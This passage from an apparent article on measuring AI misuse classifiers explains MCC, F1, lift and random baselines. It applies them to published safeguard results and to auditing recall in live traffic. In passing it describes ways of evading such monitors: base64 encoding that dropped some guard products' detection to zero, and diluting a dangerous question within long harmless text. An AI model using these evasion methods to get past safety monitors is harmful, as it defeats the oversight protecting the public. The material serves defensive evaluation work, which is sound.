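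The best threshold for MCC is hard to estimate from small samples. Holzmann and Klar repeated a simulation 1,000 times with 2,000 cases, about 50 of them positive, and the standard deviation of the best threshold was 65% of its average. With about 3,200 positive cases, it was still 17%. Many developers have only a few dozen confirmed examples of the rarest misuse, so a threshold tuned for MCC on those examples would depend largely on chance.

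Holzmann and Klar would use such measures mainly to set thresholds and rank methods, and they caution against giving much weight to the score's value. For an overall picture, they recommend the ROC curve together with plots of recall against one minus precision at several plausible prevalences.

### Comparisons on real and simulated data

Several studies have compared the measures, and most favour MCC. How relevant this is to misuse audits depends on which measures they compared MCC with.

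Imani and colleagues used three datasets with rare positives: 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent; 1,484 proteins, of which 1.35% belonged to a rare type; and 1,848 air-quality records, of which about 3% showed excess ozone. They trained four kinds of classifier on each dataset, once on the original data and once with each of four methods for adding artificial examples of the rare class, which gave 20 versions per dataset. They ranked the 20 by MCC, by F2 (a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight), by the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, and by the H-measure, which averages the loss from errors over an assumed range of values for how serious one kind of error is relative to the other.

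To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of classifiers in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| MCC compared with | Card fraud | Proteins | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| H-measure | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.25 |

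The researchers conclude that MCC and F2, rather than the ROC area, should be the main measures for very rare events. In their most striking example, a logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model, was used to detect card fraud. Adding artificial frauds to its training data with a method called SMOTE raised its false alarms from 15 to 2,019 and lowered its MCC from 0.73 to 0.23, but its ROC area rose slightly, from 0.953 to 0.968.

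The example is weaker evidence against the ROC area than it looks, because the ROC area covers every threshold and the researchers kept theirs fixed. The artificial frauds raised the model's scores, so the same threshold flagged many more payments. A bank could raise the threshold to flag fewer. The ROC area can't show that a threshold is badly placed, and MCC must be calculated at other thresholds to show that a better one is available.

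The study also doesn't compare MCC with precision and recall, although an auditor has to choose between them. On the card data, √(P·r) calculated from the published counts is within 0.007 of the MCC for all 20 versions, so MCC adds almost no information to precision and recall. Imani and colleagues left kappa out because they expected it to rank classifiers almost exactly as MCC does.

They say that MCC and F2 follow the practical costs of errors more closely than the ROC area does, but the datasets contained no information about costs. The published counts allow a rough check. The test set held 148 frauds, and the table shows which of the 20 versions has the lowest total cost at different cost ratios. CatBoost combines many small decision trees, and SVM-SMOTE and ADASYN, like SMOTE, add artificial frauds.

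| One missed fraud is as bad as | Cheapest version | Frauds caught | False alarms | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | CatBoost, original data | 115 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 5 false alarms | Random forest, SVM-SMOTE | 121 | 18 | 0.84 |
| 50 false alarms | CatBoost, SVM-SMOTE | 123 | 50 | 0.77 |
| 500 false alarms | Logistic regression, SMOTE | 130 | 2,019 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 false alarms | Logistic regression, ADASYN | 132 | 6,595 | 0.13 |

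When the two errors matter about equally, the errors of the version with the highest MCC do the least total harm, tied with those of a random forest trained on the original data. Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC for this case. When a miss is hundreds or thousands of times worse than a false alarm, the errors of the two versions with the lowest MCC of all 20 do the least harm. A developer who screens for bioweapons requests might well be in that position, but a bank rarely would be, because a miss loses it only money.

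The protein results deserve little weight because the test set contained only six proteins of the rare type. Catching four of them instead of three, with one false alarm in each case, raised MCC from 0.61 to 0.73.

*BenchMetrics*, by Canbek, Taskaya Temizel and Sagiroglu, compared 15 measures without using trained classifiers. It generated every possible table of true and false positives and negatives for a given number of cases, and judged the measures on criteria such as how smoothly each one changes and whether it gives different tables different values. MCC ranked first, but the ranking counts every table equally, and very few tables resemble misuse traffic. Of the 2,667,126 possible tables for 250 cases, only 1,247 have one or two positive cases, and none can represent a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

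Canbek and colleagues also mention an earlier result by Straube and Krell, who listed MCC, accuracy and F1 among the measures that are sensitive to the mix of classes. Their example was a classifier with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate. By the formula above, its MCC would be 0.61 on a balanced set and 0.13 when 1% of cases are positive.

Gaudreault and Branco (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Performance Assessment for Imbalanced Classification*, examined how imbalance and wrong labels affect the measures. They prefer MCC and a carefully interpolated area under the precision-recall curve to similar measures, and they advise against F1 where labels are likely to be wrong. They also urge researchers to report several fundamentally different measures. An auditor could do this by reporting precision and recall separately.

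The warning about F1 is relevant to misuse because reviewers often disagree about what counts as harmful, but MCC is not always safer. If reviewers of the million requests wrongly label 100 benign ones as harmful, and the classifier correctly leaves them unflagged, its measured recall falls from 95% to about 48%. F1 drops by 8%, from 0.159 to 0.147, while MCC drops by 29%, from 0.287 to 0.203. When precision is much lower than recall, F1 is close to twice the precision, so an error in the recall estimate has little effect on it.

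The comparison closest to misuse detection is Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They asked three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters to find toxic, offensive or hateful sentences. They didn't report MCC or kappa, but their results for single sentences contain enough detail to calculate both. These are the figures for the model LLaMA-3 on toxic comments:

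| | Half of the sentences toxic | 10.8% of the sentences toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 76% | 28% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The model classified each kind of sentence, toxic or harmless, the same way in both sets, and only the mix changed. MCC fell less than precision, as expected from the formulas, but it still fell by more than a third.

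Their main experiment casts doubt on the assumption that recall stays fixed as harm becomes rarer. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences into prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and asked the models to list the harmful ones. When they added harmless sentences but kept the number of harmful ones the same, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller share of the sentences the models listed were harmful.

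The experiment tested dilution within a single input, which differs from rarity across traffic. A classifier that processes each request separately classifies a weapons request the same way however many other requests arrive that day. But many misuse classifiers process whole conversations, and a user can surround one dangerous question with pages of harmless text. The prompts in the experiment were random collections of sentences, so the size of the effect in real conversations is uncertain. Still, a developer who measures recall on short, plainly harmful requests may overestimate it for long conversations, and every measure calculated from that recall would then be too high.

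## Whether to report a random-guessing baseline

The mix of cases in a test set affects a random guesser's score as well as a classifier's. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser cut the share of toxic sentences from half to 10.8%, LLaMA-3's precision fell from 76% to 28%. Random flags would have had a precision of 50% on the balanced set and 10.8% on the other. The model's flags were therefore about 1.5 times as precise as random ones on the balanced set and 2.6 times as precise on the other, which a reader could not tell from the 28% alone.

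Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) call a score without a baseline "basically meaningless" in *The Dutch Draw*. A developer can report a random baseline with almost no extra work, because it can be calculated from the prevalence of harmful requests in the test set and sometimes the flag rate. The baseline is most useful on enriched test sets. In real traffic, almost any classifier beats chance by a wide margin, so a reader learns much less from the comparison.

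### What a guesser scores

Suppose a rule flags a share q of all cases at random. Harm is then as common among the flagged cases as in the whole set, so precision is π. The rule flags harmful and benign cases at the same rate, so recall and the false positive rate are both q. F1 is therefore 2πq/(π + q), and kappa and MCC average zero.

The table gives these baselines for a rule that flags 10% of cases, plus the F1 of a rule that flags everything:

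| Measure | Score without looking | 1 in 10,000 harmful | Half harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | π | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Recall and false positive rate | q | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F1, random flags | 2πq/(π + q) | 0.0002 | 0.17 |
| F1, flagging everything | 2π/(1 + π) | 0.0002 | 0.67 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | about π | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
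| Informedness, kappa and MCC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random guesser can raise its F1 by flagging more requests, and on a balanced set this takes F1 from 0.17 to 0.67. Powers points out in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) that informedness removes this advantage, since a random guesser scores zero at any flag rate.

The baseline for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the share of positive cases, which is easy to overlook because the baseline for the ROC area is always 0.5. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the AUPRC of a free moderation model for 13 kinds of content, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but not the share of test cases that belong to each kind. If 2% of the cases were threatening harassment, 0.637 would be about 32 times what guessing achieves, and if 60% were, it would be barely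 above guessing. So the figures alone don't show that the model is better at recognising sexual content than threats. OpenAI links to a public test set, where readers could count the labels themselves.

### Lift

Lift is precision divided by prevalence. It measures how many times more likely a flagged request is to be harmful than a request picked at random. In the million-request example, it is 8.7% divided by 0.01%, or about 870.

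Because precision equals πr/q, lift also equals recall divided by the flag rate. For example, a rule that flagged 1,095 requests at random would catch 0.11 harmful ones on average, while the classifier catches 95 with the same number of flags.

The same classifier has a very different lift at other levels of prevalence:

| Harmful requests | Precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|
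| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% | 91 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 870 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 950 | 1,000,000 |

Precision can't exceed 100%, so lift can't exceed 1/π. On a balanced test set, even a perfect classifier has only twice the precision of random guessing. As harm becomes rarer, lift rises towards r/f, the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. This ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of harm, here 950. Because harm is rare in real traffic, lift there gives an auditor roughly the same information as r/f.

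Lift rises down the table while precision falls, so lift is a poor guide to workload. In the bottom row, where lift is highest, reviewers would open about 1,050 flags to find one harmful request. A developer who wanted to impress could accurately quote precision from an enriched test set and lift from real traffic.

### The Dutch Draw

A random-guessing baseline doesn't specify what share of cases the guesser flags, and the guesser's F1 depends on that share. On a balanced set, a developer whose classifier has an F1 of 0.60 could compare it with a guesser that flags 10% of cases and scores 0.17, and omit that flagging every case scores 0.67.

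The Dutch Draw removes the need to choose a guessing rule. For each measure, van de Bijl and colleagues consider every rule that flags a fixed number of randomly drawn cases, from none to all of them, and use the best expected score as the baseline. For F1, the best rule flags everything. For accuracy, it gives every case the more common label. For precision, kappa and MCC, the number of flags doesn't change the expected score, as long as the measure is defined. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no other rule that ignores the content of the cases does better on average, provided the measure doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

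Van de Bijl and colleagues computed the baseline for medical records from Cleveland, in which 139 of 303 people had heart disease. Labelling everyone as sick gives an F1 of 0.629. Of the five standard classifiers they trained with default settings, two scored lower, a decision tree and a k-nearest-neighbours model. The test set was a random tenth of the data, about 30 people, so the result might differ with another split. But an F1 of 0.6 looks passable when reported without the baseline, and few readers would guess that a rule using no medical information scores higher.

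Van de Bijl and colleagues treat any score below the baseline as a major warning sign, whatever measure the developer was trying to improve. This is too strict when harms are rare. In the million-request example, never flagging beats the classifier on accuracy, so a developer who followed the warning would switch off a useful safeguard. For recall, the baseline is 100%, and they rightly conclude that recall alone does not reliably indicate quality.

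### Precision-recall-gain curves

Another approach builds the baseline into the score. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale precision so that a guesser gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 1:

precision gain = (P − π) / [(1 − π)P]

The formula for precision gain divides by P because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which a linear rescaling would not fit. Recall gain uses the same formula with r in place of P. A rule that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any prevalence. Every classifier that ties with this rule on F1 falls on the diagonal between (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the plot, so a reader can see whether a classifier beats the baseline.

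Flach and Kull also consider it a mistake to take the arithmetic mean of F1 scores, even across repeated tests on one dataset. If they are right, leaderboards that rank misuse classifiers by average F1 should average the rescaled scores instead.

The method works well on test sets with plenty of harmful cases. At real prevalence it breaks down, and some algebra shows why. Substituting the formula for precision gives

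precision gain = 1 − f/r

When harm is rare, the chance correction in kappa and MCC shrinks to this same factor. In the million-request example it is 0.999. If the classifier raised 100 times as many false alarms, its precision gain would still be 0.895, although only about one flag in 1,050 would be right. Recall gain varies even less. It would be 0.9991 for a classifier that caught 10 of the 100 harmful requests and 0.999995 for one that caught 95. On the plot, nearly every useful setting of the classifier would sit in a thin strip along the right-hand edge.

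Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) found this in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* when they plotted the curve for a fraud detector with 0.3% positives. They called the area under the curve "hardly usable" in such extreme cases. Few people seem to rely on the method anyway. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, includes a new implementation because the original code had not been maintained for years.

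Siblini and colleagues prefer to recalculate precision at an agreed reference prevalence, π₀:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

The weight w makes false alarms count more when harm is rarer in the reference traffic than in the test set. This is the earlier odds conversion in a different form, and it sets the random baseline to π₀ for every classifier. On card payments with 0.17% fraud, the formula gave almost the same AUPRC as the average over many random subsamples of the data.

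The choice of reference prevalence π₀ matters a lot. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of several hundred public datasets. On the four datasets with under 1% positives, AUPRC recalculated for a balanced mix ranked the models more like the ROC area than like the original AUPRC. They advise keeping π₀ close to the true prevalence to preserve what the measure reflects. For a misuse audit, this means setting π₀ to an estimate of prevalence in live traffic. A developer who sets it to 50% hides the false alarms again.

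### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two classifiers that guard the model against biological misuse. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the content gives dangerous help. On a set of challenging cases, the reasoning model had a recall of 0.838, a precision of 0.647 and an F1 of 0.730. The card doesn't give the share of those cases that were harmful, so readers can't tell how much better that precision is than random guessing would achieve.

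A reader can still work out what the scores would mean for any assumed share. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the false positive rate:

f = r × (1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

The other columns follow from it:

| Assumed share harmful | False positive rate | Lift | F1 from flagging everything | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6.5 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 20% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 46% | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
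| 57.5% | 62% | 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 64.7% | 84% | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0 |

Precision, recall and F1 are the same in every row. If 10% of the cases were harmful, the monitor separated them well from the harmless ones. If about 57% were, flagging everything would have matched its F1, and if 64.7% were, it did no better than flagging at random. These rows are illustrations, and the card gives no basis for choosing between them. Reporting the share of harmful cases would have shown whether the monitor did better than chance, and by how much.

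That number would show how the monitor compares with random guessing on this set, but not how good it is on ordinary conversations. OpenAI built the set from jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and from borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. According to OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, where the results first appeared, biology experts labelled every example by hand. A monitor could score close to chance on cases this hard and still do very well on typical ones.

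The missing prevalence hardly matters for the fast topical classifier. On material that resembled production traffic, OpenAI measured a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for biology-related content. If biology made up 10% or less of that material, MCC would be between 0.82 and 0.84.

Later cards still don't report a random baseline. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports only recall for its monitoring system, at 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Without precision, the false positive rate or the flag rate, a reader can't calculate lift, F1 or MCC. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the monitor's test set in the same words and also gives no prevalence or random baseline.

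Leaving out precision may be justified. The test cases in both cards include borderline and plausibly high-risk conversations, examples that investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. If nearly all of them deserve a flag, precision would be close to 100% for any rule, even one that flags at random. In that case, the useful measure to report with recall is the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

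### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency supplied a list of risk indicators, and Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test the classifier. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

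Anthropic doesn't state the mix of the test set, but these three figures give it away. With no false alarms, the only errors are misses, and they make up a share π(1 − r) of all cases. So 0.052π = 0.038, and π is about 73%. (Allowing for rounding, it lies between 71% and 75%.)

The random baselines on such a set are high:

| Measure | Classifier | Best rule that ignores the prompts |
|---|---|---|
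| Precision | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MCC | 0.91 | 0 |

The classifier clearly beats all of these baselines. Its lift is only 1.37, but that is the highest possible on this set. Printing a baseline beside each score would have confirmed that the classifier works on synthetic prompts and shown that an F1 of 0.84 would be no better than guessing.

A random-guessing baseline would not have shown how the classifier performs in real traffic, because that depends on the false positive rate, and the test provides little information about false positives. If the test had 300 prompts, about 81 would have been benign. A classifier with a false positive rate of 3.6% would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 81 without a false alarm, so the test can't confidently rule out rates below that.

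If one request in 10,000 is harmful and recall stays the same, a false positive rate of 0% gives a precision of 100% and an MCC of 0.97, while a rate of 3.6% gives a precision of 0.26% and an MCC of 0.05. Correcting for chance doesn't remove this sensitivity to the false positive rate, so the test-set MCC of 0.91 is as uninformative about live traffic as the perfect test-set precision.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with its Claude models. During events in the Middle East that put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A model that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well outside the laboratory, but gave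 no counts of hits or false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate its precision or lift in deployment.

### When beating chance is too easy

Only a very bad classifier would do worse than random guessing in real traffic. In the example's traffic, a classifier that catches only half of the harmful requests and flags 5% of the benign ones would make 50 hits and about 50,000 false alarms. Its lift is 10, so a developer could truthfully call it "ten times better than random", but few developers would want to use it because 999 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong.

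The running example has the same problem in a milder form. Most of its flags are false despite an impressive-sounding lift of 870, and a guesser's score doesn't help determine whether reviewers and users can tolerate those false flags.

Van de Bijl and colleagues concede that a researcher may beat simple dummy rules "too easily", and they want their baseline reported alongside a comparison with the best existing method. Choosing the best guesser instead of an arbitrary one makes the baseline harder to beat on a balanced set, but when one request in 10,000 is harmful, even the best guesser's F1 is only 0.0002.

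This objection is convincing for live traffic, where the random baseline for precision is just the prevalence. An auditor already needs the prevalence to judge how much harm there is to catch, so reporting it again as a guesser's score adds nothing. The objection fails on test sets enriched with harmful requests. In several published test sets for misuse classifiers, more than half the requests are harmful, so a rule that flags every request gets an F1 above 0.67.

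### Stronger baselines

An auditor usually wants to know whether a classifier is worth its cost, and for this the comparison should be with something a developer might use instead. The cheapest alternative is a keyword filter. The figures for the filter below are invented, for the same million requests:

| Method | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,095 random flags | 0.1 | 1,095 | 0.01% | 1 |
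| Keyword filter | 60 | 2,000 | 2.9% | 290 |
| Classifier | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 870 |

The classifier looks 870 times better than random flagging. Compared with a word list, its flags are three times as likely to be right, and it catches 35 more harmful requests with half as many false alarms. The developer is paying for these gains over the word list. The test should include disguised requests, because a word list fails when a user encodes the text, and testing only plain requests would make the list look better than it is.

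A developer who is updating a safeguard can compare it with the version already in use. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes such a comparison, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It covers the whole safeguarded system, including the model's own refusals, so it is not a test of the monitor alone:

| System | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
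| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 0.78 |

Both systems perform far above chance, so comparing them with random guessing doesn't help in choosing between them. The older system has higher lift but lower informedness. When harm is rare, lift is close to the refusal rate on harmful requests divided by the rate on benign ones, which is about 66 for the older system (a rough figure, because the 1% is rounded) and 18 for the newer one. A direct comparison is clearer. For every 100 harmful and 100 benign requests like SecureBio's, the newer system stops about 17 more of the harmful ones and refuses about 4 more of the benign ones. An auditor can then ask whether the developer thinks that trade is worthwhile.

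Comparing a classifier with an earlier version can be unfair if the test cases were chosen because the earlier version failed on them. The jailbreaks in OpenAI's challenging set were included because a previous monitor had missed them, so that monitor's recall on them was necessarily zero, and almost any replacement would look like an improvement. An auditor should compare the two versions on cases selected without using either version's results.

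Of the easily available baselines, a general-purpose language model with a short prompt is the hardest to beat. The *BELLS Research Report*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tested this baseline with GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and other models. Each model received a prompt describing it as a classifier and had to output 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one. The general models did better than specialised products such as Lakera Guard and LLM Guard.

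Some of the specialised products detected none of the plainly worded requests in the most dangerous categories, including weapons and malware, partly because several of them could recognise harm only when a request looked like a jailbreak. Even on jailbreaks, detection could drop to zero when CeSIA encoded a prompt in base64, which rewrites text as other characters. Some of these products would still have looked adequate against a random baseline on the jailbreaks they could detect, but a customer could do better by giving a general model a couple of sentences of instructions. Newer general models are much more capable than the ones in the test, so a prompted model is probably a harder baseline to beat now.

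OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind for its own safety models. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* includes F1 scores on ToxicChat, the set of real user prompts of which about 7% are harmful:

| Method | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the safety version | 0.793 |
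| gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model | 0.810 |

Flagging everything scores 2π/(1 + π), and the safety model looks very strong against that baseline. But it scores less than 0.03 higher than the general model of the same size, and lower than the larger general model. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its safety model.

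A large prompted model is not always a realistic alternative, and OpenAI expects its safety model to remain preferable for this work because it is relatively small. A model that recognises harmful requests may also still answer them. CeSIA found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, either answering requests it had labelled harmful or refusing ones it had labelled benign. The comparison is fair only if it includes the price and delay of each method and uses the general model as a separate classifier instead of relying on its refusals.

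## What an auditor can measure in real traffic

The million-request example assumes that all four counts are known, but an auditor of real traffic has to estimate them by having people read requests. The misses are by far the hardest to count.

An auditor can estimate precision by labeling only flagged requests. If reviewers label a random 400 of the 1,095 flags, they will find about 35 harmful requests, and their estimate of precision will usually fall within 3 percentage points of the true 8.7%. They can also estimate the false positive rate from the same labels, because harmful requests are so rare that the number of benign requests is close to the full million.

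Recall, kappa and MCC also depend on how many harmful requests the classifier left unflagged. In the example, 5 of the 998,905 unflagged requests are harmful. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these requests, they have a 95% chance of finding no misses. When a sample of n cases contains no positives, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Here that is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 misses among all the unflagged requests, so recall could be anywhere from 95/395, or 24%, to 100%.

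| Measure | Which requests need labels | What these two samples show |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | None | 0.11% |
| Precision | Flagged | 6% to 12% |
| False positive rate | Flagged | About 0.1% |
| Recall | Flagged and unflagged | 24% to 100% |
| Lift | Flagged and unflagged | 220 to 910 |
| MCC | Flagged and unflagged | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Kappa | Flagged and unflagged | 0.13 to 0.16 |

The last four ranges treat the 95 hits as known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Kappa's range is narrow only because false alarms dominate kappa, which would hardly change even if the classifier missed three quarters of the harmful requests.

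In the 5% of cases where the sample contains a miss, that miss counts as about 100, and the estimate of recall drops to 49%. The auditor will therefore almost always estimate recall at 100% or 49%, when it is actually 95%. Reading more requests improves the estimate very slowly. To rule out a recall below 90%, reviewers would have to read about 240,000 unflagged requests and find no miss. At a minute each, that would take one person two years. Because there are actually 5 misses, the reviewers would have only about a one in four chance of finding none.

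### Searching where misses are likely

An auditor can use the classifier's scores to decide which requests to read. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the unflagged requests into bands by score.
2. Read a larger share of the high-scoring bands than of the low-scoring ones.
3. Count each miss as one divided by the share of its band that reviewers read.

Suppose 4 of the 5 misses are among the 5,000 requests that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read all 5,000, so each miss there counts once. They also read a sample of 5,000 from the remaining 993,905 requests, where each miss they found would count 199 times. They will probably find only the 4 misses near the threshold, which gives an estimated recall of 96%. That is a much better estimate than they would get from a plain random sample of 10,000 requests.

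The guarantee is weaker, however. If reviewers find no misses in 5,000 low-scoring requests, there could still be about 600 among the rest, and recall could be as low as 14%. If they happened to read the fifth miss, they would estimate 203 misses and a recall of 32%. The estimates average out to the right number of misses over many repetitions, but an auditor usually gets only one estimate.

To narrow the range, the auditor has to assume that low-scoring requests are almost never harmful. That assumption is least safe for disguised requests. If a user encodes a weapons question well enough to evade the classifier, the question will score as low as a request for a recipe.

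Another model can help with the search if it makes mistakes on different requests than the classifier does. Suppose a large general-purpose model reads the whole million, and people confirm that 80 of the requests it flags are harmful. If the classifier had flagged 76 of those 80, its estimated recall is 95%, with a confidence interval of about 88% to 98%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

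The estimate is right only if the two models' failures are independent, which is a strong assumption for two language models that may have learned from similar data. If the traffic also contained 100 encoded harmful requests that neither model could recognise, the classifier's true recall would be 48%, but the estimate would still be 95%.

### Planting test requests

An auditor can avoid searching traffic for harmful requests by sending known ones through the live service and counting how many the classifier flags. If it flags 190 out of 200, recall on those requests is 95%, with a range of about 91% to 97%. These 200 requests give a tighter estimate than 10,000 random ones because every planted request counts toward recall.

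The auditor has to remove the planted requests before calculating anything else. The example's traffic has only 100 real harmful requests, so adding 200 planted ones would triple the prevalence. Measured precision would rise from 8.7% to 22%, although the number of false alarms would not change.

The main assumption is that planted requests resemble real misuse. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of plainly worded requests and 40% of disguised ones. Its overall recall is 84% if a fifth of real harmful requests are disguised, and 68% if half of them are. Planting requests lets the auditor measure recall for each kind, but not the share of real harmful requests that are disguised. That share is hard to estimate because successfully disguised requests go unnoticed. Reporting recall for each kind of request is therefore more honest than reporting a single average.

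### Combining a test with live traffic

Once an auditor has precision from live flags and recall from planted requests, the missing counts follow:

harmful requests = flags × precision / recall

In the example, the estimated number of harmful requests is 1,095 × 0.087 / 0.95, or about 100, so the classifier missed about 5. The auditor can also estimate MCC, which is close to √(P·r) when harm is rare. With the ranges above for precision and recall, MCC is between about 0.23 and 0.34. Most of that uncertainty comes from precision, and labelling more flagged requests would reduce it.

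An auditor with no access to live flags can try to calculate precision and MCC by putting the test set's recall and false positive rate, along with an outside estimate of prevalence, into the earlier formulas. This assumes that both rates carry over to real users. The false positive rate is a particular problem, as it was for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. If a test gives one false alarm on 1,000 ordinary benign prompts, recall is 95% and one request in 10,000 is harmful, precision could be anywhere from 1.7% to 79%, and MCC from 0.13 to 0.87. The flag rate in the developer's logs would narrow both ranges, because it limits how high the false positive rate can be.

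A study of security incidents illustrates the work needed to measure precision and recall separately. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) examined whether real incidents support an expert ranking of the main security risks in software built on language models. Three language models sorted 6,639 incident reports into 20 categories of risk. To measure precision, people checked 323 of the classifications by hand. To measure recall, a reviewer judged 1,200 incidents, including ones on which the three models disagreed, reading each incident's text before seeing the models' answers. The precision estimates also drew on these judgments.

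Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection down to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings, so an overall average would have been of little use. One category had a single precision check, and the 90% interval for its precision ran from 3% to 78%. All 323 checks came from technical security reports, and none from the 342 news-style reports of harm caused by AI. For the news-style reports, Lambros and Wilson assumed that any precision from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

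Recall was harder to measure. In the news-style reports, the researchers could not measure it directly for 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed a value of around 1%. Such an assumption can determine the result. In the million-request example, assuming 1% recall would turn 95 hits into an estimate of 9,500 harmful requests instead of 100. For three categories whose recall the researchers couldn't estimate, the combined ranking leaves out the incident data and uses only the experts' votes. An auditor could likewise leave recall blank for types of harm where nobody has measured it.

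### Confidence intervals for MCC

Published MCC scores rarely come with a margin of error. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, derive two ways to calculate one. Both treat the four counts as the result of a simple random sample, and use calculus to work out how much random variation in the counts would change MCC (statisticians call this the delta method). The simple version adds and subtracts the same margin on either side of the score. The other first stretches the scale with Fisher's z transformation,

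z = ½ ln[(1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC)]

then calculates the interval for z and converts its ends back to MCC. The result can be lopsided and always stays between −1 and 1. Itaya and colleagues warn that the simple version needs large samples and middling scores, because MCC estimates are often highly skewed.

A sample that would usually count as large can be too small when harmful requests are rare. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the example's traffic has a 37% chance of containing no harmful request, in which case neither MCC nor an interval for it is meaningful. If the sample contains one harmful request, and the classifier catches it but also raises 10 false alarms, MCC is 0.30 and the simple interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58.

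A sample of 100,000 can still give an interval that ignores uncertainty about recall. Suppose it contains 10 harmful requests, all caught, and 100 false alarms. MCC is again 0.30, and both methods give an interval of about 0.21 to 0.39. The formula uses the observed share of misses to calculate how much that share could vary. Because the observed share is zero, the calculated variation is also zero, and the interval treats recall as certainly 100%. Yet catching 10 out of 10 is compatible with a recall as low as 69%. Such a result is not unusual, since a classifier with a recall of 95% catches all ten about 60% of the time.

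The formulas also don't apply directly to samples weighted toward high scores or containing planted requests, because those are not simple random samples. Separate intervals for precision and recall are easier to calculate and let readers see which of the two is uncertain.

Itaya and colleagues also give methods for comparing two classifiers on the same cases, and here the unknown misses matter much less. When harm is rare,

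MCC ≈ hits / √(flags × harmful requests)

Both classifiers receive the same harmful requests, so the number of those requests cancels when an auditor divides one classifier's recall or MCC by the other's. The invented keyword filter made 60 hits with 2,060 flags. Once reviewers have labelled its flags and the classifier's, they know that the classifier catches 1.6 times as many harmful requests and has 2.2 times the MCC, even if they don't know how many harmful requests both methods missed. An auditor can therefore judge whether a new version is better than an old one long before anyone can measure the recall or MCC of either.

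### When the labels are wrong

These estimates assume that reviewers label requests correctly. Even very careful reviewers might wrongly label one benign request in 1,000 as harmful. Across the million requests, that would produce about 1,000 mistaken labels, ten times the number of requests that really are harmful.

If the mistakes fall evenly, nearly all of them land on unflagged requests, where they look like misses:

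| Measure | Correct labels | With 0.1% of benign requests mislabelled |
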